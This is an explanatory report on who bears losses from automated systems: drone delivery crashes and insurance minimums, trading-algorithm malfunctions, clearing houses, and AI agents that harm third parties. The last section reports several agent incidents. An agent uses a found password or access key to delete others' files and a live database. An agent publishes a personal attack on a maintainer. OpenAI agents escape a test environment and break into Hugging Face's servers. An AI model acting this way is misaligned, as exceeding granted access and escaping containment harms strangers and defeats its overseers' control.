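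Suppose the first drone had landed on a worker. In a state that requires proof of negligence, the worker would have to show that two scans a day were too few, or that a reasonable company would have used drones that could detect a crane. Amazon could reply that the crane went up after a proper check. Someone hit by the second drone would have a much stronger case. The first drone reached the crane less than two minutes after leaving the depot, so if the second was on a similar outbound flight, it took off several minutes after the first had crashed. Amazon would have to explain why it was still launching. Under Britain's rule, both people would have the same claim, and neither would have to prove that Amazon was negligent.

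The drones left some paint on the crane but caused no structural damage. Its operator still had to stop work, lower the boom and inspect it. If a construction firm lost a day's work and nothing was broken, most of its loss would be purely financial, and the firm might recover none of it. The report does not record who paid for the lost time.

In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 delivery drone cut an internet cable in Waco, Texas, after a delivery, and then made a controlled landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an investigation. Amazon said it had apologised and paid to repair the customer's cable. In February 2026 another MK30 struck an apartment building in Richardson, near Dallas.

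A similar accident happened in suburban Detroit in November 2026. A drone that had just delivered shampoo hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and became entangled in power lines (Slashdot, *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe*, 2026). It came down on a residential garage, and the FAA is investigating (Betz, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, 2026).

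Amazon can easily pay for a cable, and paying costs less than arguing about it. Small payments like this are weak evidence of what would happen after a severe head injury, when a negligence defence might save the company millions.

Amazon both designs and flies the MK30, so operator liability falls on the firm that can change the drone's behaviour, as it does with Waymo. A delivery company that bought its drones would need a right of recourse or a contract to pass the cost of poor obstacle detection on to the manufacturer.

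### How much insurance stands behind a claim

Drone delivery companies in the US need two kinds of federal permission. The FAA certifies that they can fly safely, and the US Department of Transportation gives them a license to carry goods for money, which comes with a minimum insurance requirement.

eCFR's *§ 205.5 Minimum coverage*, from the official online collection of federal regulations, sets different minimums for different carriers. An ordinary airline flying small aircraft must carry cover of $300,000 for each person hurt on the ground and $2 million for each aircraft in an accident. For "air taxi" operators, the figures are $75,000 per person and $300,000 per aircraft, plus $100,000 for property. The Department of Transportation's *Notice to UAS Operators Proposing to Engage in Air Transportation*, signed in 2018, says that the air taxi category is appropriate for companies delivering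 goods by drone. So the lowest tier normally applies to them.

Some may fall outside even that tier. According to the notice, carriage within a single state counts as "air transportation" only in some circumstances, such as when more than a trivial volume of the goods is on a longer continuous journey. Shampoo that came from a warehouse in another state might qualify, while a pizza from a local restaurant might not.

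The current regulation dates from 1992, and American consumer prices have more than doubled since then. The National Spinal Cord Injury Statistical Center estimates that the most severe neck injuries cost more than $1 million in the first year. Juries can set much higher figures when they include pain and lost quality of life. The jury in the Key Largo case valued Dillon Angulo's injuries at about $70 million, more than 900 times the air taxi minimum for one person.

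In the EU, the minimum insurance an aircraft must carry rises with its weight. Regulation 785/2004 requires cover of 750,000 special drawing rights per accident for aircraft under 500 kg, and 1.5 million for those from 500 kg up to 1,000 kg. A special drawing right is a unit based on several currencies, and 750,000 of them are worth about $1 million. The largest airliners need cover of 700 million special drawing rights. Britain kept these minimums after leaving the EU. The regulation exempts model aircraft under 20 kg. National law determines who is liable.

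The table uses one hypothetical case in which an 80-pound delivery drone hits a woman in her garden and her injury costs $2 million. The last column assumes that she wins her claim and that the operator has only the minimum insurance and no other assets.

| Where it happens | What she must prove | Minimum cover for her injury | Loss left with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state with a negligence rule | The drone hurt her and the operator was careless | $75,000 | $1,925,000 |
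| US state with strict liability | The drone hurt her | $75,000 | $1,925,000 |
| Britain | The drone hurt her | About $1 million | About $1 million |

Unlike the Rome caps, these minimums do not limit what the operator owes. If the victim's losses exceed the policy limit, she can pursue the operator's own assets for the rest. Amazon could easily pay, but a start-up that leased its drones might have almost nothing. An operator with few assets also has less to lose, which weakens strict liability as an incentive to take care. If the woman in the first row can't prove carelessness, the policy pays her nothing.

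### The proposed Part 108

Drone delivery companies currently need a Part 135 certificate from the FAA, the same type small charter airlines need, plus an exemption or waiver to fly beyond the operator's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine. Congress required a final version within 16 months, by December 7, 2026. The final version had not appeared by December 3, when Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since July 10.

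*Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a system built around companies, with no requirement for individually licensed pilots. Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and would mostly fly at or below 400 feet. Manufacturers would test them against industry standards. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for riskier or larger operations, and would have to report any property damage above $500.

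Delivery permits would cover fleets of up to 100 drones weighing up to 55 pounds each and would allow flights over suburban housing, according to Supply Chain Dive. Amazon's MK30 drone is too heavy for such a permit, so the company would need a certificate, which involves closer FAA scrutiny.

Crowell & Moring's summary mentions no new insurance minimum. The existing minimum is part of a separate Department of Transportation licence, so a new safety rule would not necessarily change it. If the department kept large delivery drones in the air taxi category, a 1,300-pound drone would need no more cover than an 80-pound one. Europe would require twice as much cover for the heavier drone as for the lighter one. The federal minimum for carriers does not appear to apply to companies that spray crops or survey power lines, because they do not carry goods for others.

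The reporting duty could help victims. In a state that requires proof of negligence, a person hit by a drone needs to know whether the company has had similar accidents, and reports of small property damage would provide a record if the FAA released them. Global Aerospace, an insurer, also expects the rule's clear division of roles within each company to simplify claims, according to its commentary *Normalizing BVLOS (Beyond Visual Line of Sight)*.

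### Making other pilots pay to be seen

The most disputed part of the proposal concerns collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Crewed aircraft now have priority over drones. Part 108 would give drones the right of way over a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, the standard system, or an approved alternative such as a portable beacon.

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice reopening the proposal for comment, lists the exceptions. Drones would still yield to crewed aircraft that are taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed the right-of-way proposal.

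A duty to yield normally works because each party can see the other, but a pilot in a small plane would struggle to spot an 80-pound drone in time. The drones also would not transmit ADS-B data, according to an Experimental Aircraft Association analysis quoted by General Aviation News (2025). A pilot could therefore meet the duty reliably only by avoiding the area or buying a beacon, after which the drone would have to yield. The FAA says it considered requiring ADS-B for crewed flights below 500 feet but held back because of the cost and burden, though the right-of-way rule would still put much of that cost on pilots.

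Putting beacons on small planes might still be the cheapest way to prevent collisions with drones. In an invented example, a company flies 100 drones in an area used by 200 small planes without beacons. Sensors to detect those planes would cost $20,000 per drone, or $2 million in all, while beacons would cost $1,000 per plane, or $200,000. If both worked equally well, the beacons would be the better choice. Several commenters told the FAA that the sensors would be prohibitively expensive and had not been shown to improve safety.

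But the people who install the cheapest precaution do not have to be the ones who pay for it. The drone company could buy all 200 beacons and still save $1.8 million compared with fitting sensors. Under the proposal it has no reason to do so, because the pilots must buy beacons or give way. The proposal also distorts the company's decision to start flying. If the delivery service were worth $150,000 after its other costs, the company would launch it, even though pilots would then have to spend $200,000 on beacons. If the company had to pay for the beacons, it would launch the service only if it were worth more than $200,000.

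The AOPA, which represents private aircraft owners and pilots, objected that the FAA was changing the rules because drone operators found it "too difficult or expensive" to equip themselves to share responsibility. Agricultural pilots have particular reason to worry because they work at the heights where the drones would fly. Their association, the NAAA, said in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions would severely endanger low-flying crewed aircraft.

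Beacons also help pilots avoid each other, which could justify asking pilots to pay part of the cost. But this is a weak reason to make them pay all of it when the new traffic makes the purchase necessary.

The rule could also change who pays after a collision. If a plane without a beacon hit a drone that had the right of way, the drone company would argue that the pilot had broken a safety rule. Courts commonly treat such a violation as evidence of negligence, and sometimes as conclusive proof, so it could reduce or defeat the pilot's claim. If the wreckage fell on a family's house in a state that requires proof of negligence, the family might have to seek most of its compensation from the pilot, and federal law does not generally require private pilots to carry liability insurance. In New Jersey, the family could hold the owners strictly liable without first proving who should have given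 way.

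## Who pays when a trading algorithm malfunctions?

A faulty trading algorithm usually hurts its operator first, because the firm owns whatever the algorithm buys and often has to resell it at a loss. Other investors can also lose money by trading at prices the algorithm has distorted, and they rarely get any of it back. By contrast, when a delivery drone falls on someone, the operator may lose little compared with the victim.

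### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1 the New York Stock Exchange started a program for small investors' orders, and Knight had written software to take part. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had copied the new code to only seven of Knight's eight servers and that no one had checked the work (*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2013).

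When trading opened at 9:30 a.m., customers' orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The function split each order into small pieces, sent them to the market, and was supposed to stop once the order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares traded, without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. Knight's engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

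Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Knight Capital Group (2012) said the next day that the errors had not harmed its clients, but other traders were more exposed. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. The SEC found that some traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

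Knight's losses therefore did not compensate the people it had harmed. Someone who sold to Knight at an inflated price made money, while someone who bought the same stock from a third party at that price lost money and received nothing from Knight. Negligence law would ordinarily not help that buyer either, because the loss is purely financial.

Knight's shareholders bore most of the $460 million trading loss. Five days after the malfunction, Knight raised $400 million by issuing preferred shares that the new investors could convert into about 73 percent of its common stock (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The SEC later fined Knight $12 million (SEC, 2013). The fine was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so nearly all of the financial pressure to be careful came from the loss itself.

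### The flash crash

Knight would have lost much less if the exchanges had cancelled its trades. They had cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010.

On the afternoon of the May 6 flash crash, an investor used an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume rises in a panic, so the algorithm, working as designed, sold faster as the market fell.

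Many other firms' automated systems stopped buying. The Dow Jones index dropped almost 5.5 percent in five minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next minute and a half. For some shares the only remaining bids were "stub quotes", token offers that dealers post because they must quote a price, and that they never expect anyone to accept. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, described a stock that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40.

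After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before the plunge. Anyone who had sold a $40 share for a penny had the trade canceled, but anyone who had sold one for $17, 57.5 percent below $40, had to accept the loss.

Many of the sellers had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell automatically if a share falls to a certain price. Schapiro (2010), in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, put the stop-loss orders triggered in that half hour at more than $2 billion. If those orders were filled at 10 percent below the closing price, an assumption she offered only as an illustration, individual investors lost more than $200 million. Listeners to the radio program Marketplace had complained of large tax bills from these forced sales. In an interview with Marketplace (2011), Schapiro acknowledged that many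 people had sold at unreasonably low prices and that their trades had not been canceled.

Nobody had to compensate them. This was a residual risk in the strict sense, and small investors carried much of it.

### Deciding which trades to cancel

The exchanges had chosen the 60 percent cut-off after the event, when they already knew who would gain and lose. In September 2010 they adopted thresholds for future events, which the SEC approved in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010). The table shows the main thresholds for normal trading hours.

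| Stocks affected within five minutes | How far from the reference price a trade must be |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 3%, 5% or 10%, depending on the share price |
| 5 to 19 | 10% |
| 20 or more | 30% |

A wider malfunction therefore leaves a larger share of its bad trades in place. The new rules also let an exchange depart from these thresholds because of a technical fault only if the fault was in the exchange's own systems, not in a broker's software.

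The New York Stock Exchange reviewed irregular trading in 140 stocks after Knight's errors but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Schapiro defended that outcome and saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes across the market, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

Cancelling a trade can move the loss to someone who did nothing wrong. In a hypothetical case, a share is worth $20, but a broker's faulty algorithm is buying it at ever higher prices. A dealer sells the algorithm 100 shares at $26.20 and, to avoid being short, immediately buys 100 from an investor at $25.80, expecting to make $40. The price then returns to $20, and the exchange cancels every trade at least 30 percent away from that price. This cancels her sale, at 31 percent above, but not her purchase, at 29 percent above, so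 she is left with shares worth $580 less than she paid.

| | If both trades stand | If the exchange cancels the first |
|---|---|---|
| Broker with the faulty algorithm | Loses $620 | Loses nothing |
| Dealer | Gains $40 | Loses $580 |
| Investor who sold to the dealer | Gains $580 | Gains $580 |

Dealers who expect this to happen will stop trading when prices look strange, which is when they are most needed. Four commenters on the 2010 rules wanted exchanges to adjust the price of a bad trade rather than cancel it. If the exchange had repriced the dealer's sale to just under $26, she would have kept almost $20 and the broker would have lost almost $600.

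Cancelling trades is more justified when the person who lost money was not at fault, as with the stop-loss orders. But the rules are based on price, not on who made the mistake, so a cancellation that protects a small investor also protects a careless firm that traded at the same price.

Price limits avoid some of this trouble by preventing the trades. Since 2013, US exchanges have blocked trades outside a moving band around each share's recent average price, usually 5 percent either way for large companies, and have paused trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. Simpler pauses already existed when Knight's software failed, and in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro credited them with limiting the damage. An algorithm can still lose a large sum inside the band if it trades enough shares.

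### The broker's duty of control

In the United States, a broker with direct access to an exchange has to check orders before they go out. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders of implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

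When a client connects its own algorithm to the market through a broker, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires the broker to keep "direct and exclusive control" of the main risk checks, with limited exceptions. This puts the duty on a firm that may not have written the algorithm but can stop its orders. The broker also has money at stake, since it generally has to complete the client's trades if the client can't pay.

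The duty is to have reasonable controls, so it resembles the duty in negligence law. Knight breached it. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the Power Peg error, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software sending the orders. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the new code could have prevented the incident.

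Knight had a strong financial reason to make that check, which would have cost almost nothing, but it did not know where its risks were. Its case supports requiring specific controls even when a firm already pays for its own mistakes.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Britain imposed much larger fines, relative to the firm's loss, in a case where the algorithm worked. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the system showed 711 warnings in a single window with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader clicked past all the warnings that a trader could override.

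Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. An algorithm then began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small pieces, as the trader had instructed, and further controls suspended most of that. The bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, about 15 minutes after placing the order. During those minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had limited the total size of such orders since 2013, but the London desk had no such limit.

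Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). Together the fines came to about $78 million. The PRA treated the failures as more serious because it had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls.

Fining Citigroup made economic sense because the bank's own loss did not include the losses of investors who sold during the dip. Without a fine, it would have had too little reason to prevent the error. But the fines did not compensate those investors. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange where the fall began, saw no reason to cancel any trades, according to BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*.

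### When the exchange's own systems fail

Exchanges have more ways to limit the cost of their own faults. In July 2025 a technical problem stopped Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges from sending out order information, and they cancelled all share trades made in Stockholm, Helsinki and Iceland after that moment (Markets Media, *Nasdaq Nordic Cancels Equity, ETP & Equity Derivatives Trades*, 2025). This was reasonable because traders could no longer see the market properly, but anyone who had made an offsetting trade elsewhere would have been in the same position as the dealer in the example.

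Exchanges also cap what they owe their members. In May 2012 a software fault at Nasdaq delayed the start of trading in Facebook's shares and left brokers unsure for hours which of their orders had gone through. The Swiss bank UBS reported losing more than $350 million. Knight lost $35.4 million, according to City A.M., less than three months before its own software failed. Nasdaq's rules capped its liability far below those amounts. With the SEC's approval it offered brokers up to $62 million, and it later paid $26.5 million to settle claims by retail investors.

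A liability cap keeps a single malfunction from bankrupting an exchange that thousands of firms depend on. But the exchange then bears only a small part of the harm it causes, and ordinary investors may have to rely on their broker's goodwill. In June 2024, after a technical fault led the New York Stock Exchange to halt trading in Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, customers of Interactive Brokers placed buy orders during the halt. Some of the orders went through at up to about $740,000 a share, well above the usual price. The broker took over many of these trades to spare its customers. It could afford the resulting loss of about $48 million, but other brokers are not guaranteed to do the same.

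### A mistake between two programs

In some markets, only the platform's terms and general contract law apply. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades that computer programs had made without human involvement.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own software to supply many of the prices on it. In April 2017 the software lost its connection to outside prices after Quoine changed some passwords, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and it bought ether for them at any available price. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the normal rate, for when market data ran short. B2C2's program sold roughly 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin, for more than 3,000 bitcoin.

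Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, because Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible. Courts can sometimes cancel a deal if one side knew the other was making a fundamental mistake. Since a program doesn't know anything, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and believed. He had not expected anyone to trade at the fallback price by mistake, so the majority upheld the contracts. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who saw the price would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

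The result left the loss with the firm whose systems had failed, which gives exchanges a reason to maintain them. But it also gave B2C2 a windfall of about 3,000 bitcoin from trades at a price that nobody would knowingly have paid. The majority's test will be harder to apply to AI agents. B2C2's program always responded to the same inputs in the same way, so a judge could ask why its programmer had chosen the number 10. The developer of an agent that works out its own strategy may never have thought about the price. If a court can find no human who knew of the mistake, the trade will stand, however absurd it is. Mance's approach would still work, because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have seen.

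### How a clearing house shares a loss

These rules assume that the firm at fault can pay, and Knight came close to being unable to. A clearing house protects traders against that danger by standing between every buyer and seller. If a member fails, the others still get paid, and the loss falls in a fixed order:

1. the margin, or security deposit, that the failed member posted against its trades;
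2. the failed member's contribution to a shared default fund;
3. a set amount of the clearing house's own capital;
4. the other members' contributions to the fund.

If that is not enough, the clearing house can usually demand more from the surviving members.

The best-known recent test came from a trader's bad bet, not a software fault. Einar Aas, a Norwegian member of Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm, traded electricity contracts with his own money. He had bet that the gap between Nordic and German power prices would narrow. In September 2018 it widened by about 17 times its usual daily movement, and he could not post the extra margin the clearing house demanded. The clearing house declared him in default and auctioned his positions.

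His margin and his contribution to the fund fell €114 million short of the loss. Nasdaq's own capital covered €7 million of that, or 6 percent. The other members' contributions covered the remaining €107 million, about two-thirds of the fund, and they had to refill it within days.

The system passed the compensation test, since the traders on the other side of Aas's bets got their money, but it did less well on prevention. Members who may have to pay for each other's failures have a reason to insist on strict entry rules and high margins, but they could not see how large Aas's positions were. The clearing house could see the positions and set the margin, yet it bore only 6 percent of the shortfall, far below the 60 percent threshold in the robotaxi example. Sweden's financial regulator partly closed this gap in 2021 by fining Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor, or about €30 million.

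Many cryptocurrency exchanges have no members who cover their losses. When a losing customer's collateral and the exchange's reserves run out, some of these exchanges close other customers' winning positions to cover the remaining loss. Customers who bet correctly then bear that loss, although they had no way to monitor the ones who failed. Exchanges closed winning positions this way on a large scale in October 2025, during a crash in which more than $19 billion of positions were liquidated.

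### AI agents that trade

Rule 15c3-5 covers all orders, so an American broker has to check those from a client's AI agent like any others. India has gone further for small investors who trade by algorithm. Rules that its securities regulator extended to all brokers in April 2026 treat the broker as the principal and the algorithm's supplier as its agent. Each algorithm's orders carry an identifying tag, which lets an exchange shut down one faulty program without stopping the others. Suppliers of "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user can't see, must also register with the regulator, and most AI agents would fall into that category.

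These rules deal with a single malfunctioning agent and would do little about a crash caused by many agents that each behave acceptably. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and make a shock worse by selling at the same time. If every order stayed within its broker's limits, no broker would have broken a rule. As in 2010, the loss would stay with whoever sold near the bottom.

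### What would work outside the market

A regulator could apply the idea of advance payment to roads and low airspace by requiring a robotaxi or drone company to deposit money before it starts operating and to add more as its fleet grows. This would reduce the problem of developers that can't pay when they are at fault. A clearing house can recalculate margin every day because market prices show how much each member has lost, but a serious spinal injury may take years to value. The deposit would therefore have to be based on estimates, as an insurance premium is.

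Automatic halts are probably the most useful trading rule to copy. If the first drone's crash into the Arizona crane had automatically grounded Amazon's fleet, the second drone might never have hit it. But stopping machines is riskier than stopping trades, because a grounded drone has to land somewhere and a robotaxi that halts in the road can block an ambulance.

Monitoring among members would be harder to reproduce with robotaxi companies. If they shared one another's losses, they would want to inspect each other's software and crash records, but they are rivals and guard both closely. A shared pool for injured people would also need to charge safer companies lower levies.

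Cancelling trades has no equivalent on the road, because no one can reverse a collision. A clearing house protects only people whose trades pass through it, and it guarantees them payment but not a fair price, so the investor whose stop-loss order sold a $40 share for $17 received only $17. Similarly, an arrangement that robotaxi companies designed to protect one another would not help a pedestrian unless it gave the pedestrian a direct claim.

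## Who pays when an AI agent harms someone who never used it?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as sending emails, running code or making payments. American brokers have to check a trading algorithm's orders before they reach the market, but nobody has a comparable duty to check an agent's actions on the open internet, where it can harm anyone with a website, an inbox or files stored online. Most of that harm is loss of money, data or reputation, which tort law compensates less readily than physical injury.

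### From the model to the stranger

Several parties are usually involved in building and using an agent. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the underlying model. An application builder connects the model to tools, such as a mailbox or a file system, and sells the result. An operator, usually a business, deploys the agent, and a user, often one of its employees, tells it what to do. Both the model developer and the application builder can change how the agent behaves, so they share the role that Waymo fills alone on the road.

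In a hypothetical case, a firm that manages office buildings pays an application builder $200 a month for an office agent. An employee tells the agent to delete old files. The agent finds an old email in which a former tenant, an architect, sent the firm a password so that it could download a floor plan. The agent uses the password to log in to her storage account and deletes her project files. Redrawing the plans costs her $50,000, and she loses contracts that would have earned her $150,000.

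She can't sue the agent, because the law treats software as property, which cannot be a defendant (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). She could sue the employee for negligence, but telling an office agent to delete old files is hardly careless, and the employee probably couldn't pay $200,000.

The management firm is a better target. She could argue that the firm was negligent to let an agent read a mailbox full of passwords and delete files without asking anyone. But a court might find the firm's conduct reasonable if other firms commonly do the same.

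She could sue the application builder for negligence or defective design. Her lawyers could propose a simple alternative design in which the agent asks the user before deleting anything outside the customer's own account. That is much easier to prove than a better braking system for a robotaxi, because the builder can add the step without retraining a neural network. But American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a user who had died proceed with product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app.

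The model developer will say it only supplied a component. American law usually holds a component's maker liable only if the component itself was defective or the maker substantially helped build it into the product that caused the harm. The architect could reply that a model that will use a stranger's password is defective in any application.

All these defendants could also argue that she suffered a purely financial loss. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual* (2007) that people can sue over electronic records for conversion, the tort of taking or destroying another person's property. However, conversion requires an intentional act, and nobody at the management firm meant to touch her files. Negligence law can cover the files if a court treats them as property, but otherwise she may recover nothing, however careless the firm was. The EU's new product directive would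 not help her either, because she used the files for work.

### How supplier terms move the loss

If the management firm pays the architect in full, its contract will probably prevent it from recovering the money from the application builder. *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for business customers by the law firm Clifford Chance, says suppliers typically provide such software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and reliability. They also exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer has paid. A supplier may promise to cover some third-party copyright claims, but that promise usually doesn't extend to what an agent does.

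If the cap is one year's fees, the firm can recover at most $2,400 of the $200,000, or 1.2 percent. The exclusion for lost data might reduce that to nothing. A large customer can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a small firm buying a standard product usually can't.

None of these terms bind the architect, who never agreed to them, so she can sue the application builder for the whole $200,000. But many supply contracts also require the customer to reimburse the supplier for claims arising from the customer's use of the product. A builder that had paid her could then seek that money from the management firm. The terms therefore tend to leave the final loss with a firm that can't rewrite the software.

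The effect on safety depends on how well customers understand this. Suppose the builder has 10,000 customers, and its agents destroy strangers' files 20 times a year, at a cost of $200,000 each time. A check before every deletion outside the customer's account would cost $1 million a year and prevent 15 of those losses, worth $3 million. If strangers can claim only from the customers, and the cap limits what each customer can recover from the builder to $2,400, the check saves the builder at most $36,000 a year. If customers have to pay strangers in full, the check saves them an average of $300 a year each and costs $100 per customer.

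Liability can therefore lead operators to demand safer agents. Robotaxi passengers lack this financial incentive because they pay nothing when the car hits a pedestrian. But an operator will pay for the check only if it knows about the risk and has enough assets to worry about a $200,000 claim, so many small firms will buy the cheaper agent.

### When the victim is a customer

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI system involved a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay.

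In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

The ruling is less useful to the architect than it looks, because she had not relied on anything the agent told her. Moffatt had lost only money, but negligent misrepresentation is one of the exceptions to the rule against compensating purely financial loss. He won because he was a customer who had reasonably relied on what the airline told him.

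A more serious accident in April 2026 involved PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent, made by Cursor, ran on a model made by Anthropic. It had found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. Railway later recovered the data.

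PocketOS operated the agent, so its contracts governed its own losses. But the rental businesses had also lost their booking records, and some had drivers arriving to collect cars. Those businesses had a contract with PocketOS and probably none with Cursor or Anthropic over this agent. If the data had been lost permanently, they could have claimed against PocketOS, a small software company, but what it could recover from its suppliers would have depended on terms like those Clifford Chance describes. An agent's mistake can therefore harm people several contracts removed from it, such as these drivers, who may never have heard of the agent.

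### When the victim is a stranger

Courts have decided few claims by people who never used the AI system that harmed them. Mark Walters, a radio host, brought one of the first after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company. It found that OpenAI had not been negligent and that Walters had suffered no damage, because the journalist neither believed nor published the claim. It also found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the claim as fact, partly because ChatGPT had given the journalist warnings about errors.

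An agent can go further and publish the claim itself. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to comments and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. Defamation law protects reputation without requiring physical damage, so this kind of victim may have a better claim than the architect. He still has to identify the operator and show that the post contained false statements of fact, not just insults.

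Job applicants have made some progress against a supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening software Workday sold to employers rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had delegated the rejection of applicants to it. The ruling rests on employment law, which covers an employer's agents, so it would not automatically help someone with an ordinary negligence claim.

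The largest dispute concerns Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI had trained the models, built the test environment and run the agents, so no customer was involved.

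Hugging Face asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Hugging Face had not sued by late September. It could bargain this way because it is at the centre of the AI industry, but the architect had no such leverage.

Others have sued instead. On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST says OpenAI also broke the state's computer crime law, which requires a defendant to have acted "knowingly". LASST argues that OpenAI's staff either knew what the agents were doing or deliberately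 avoided finding out.

To bring this kind of claim, LASST must show that it was harmed itself. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public instead of doing other work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That is a slight injury, and OpenAI may well challenge it. The company calls the suit "completely without merit." LASST is asking for court orders and legal fees, not damages.

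California's attorney general sued on November 16, alleging public nuisance and unfair business practices. The state wants OpenAI to change how it works and to pay penalties. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, quotes a company spokesperson who said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. The spokesperson also suggested the state had singled OpenAI out, since other AI firms have faced similar difficulties.

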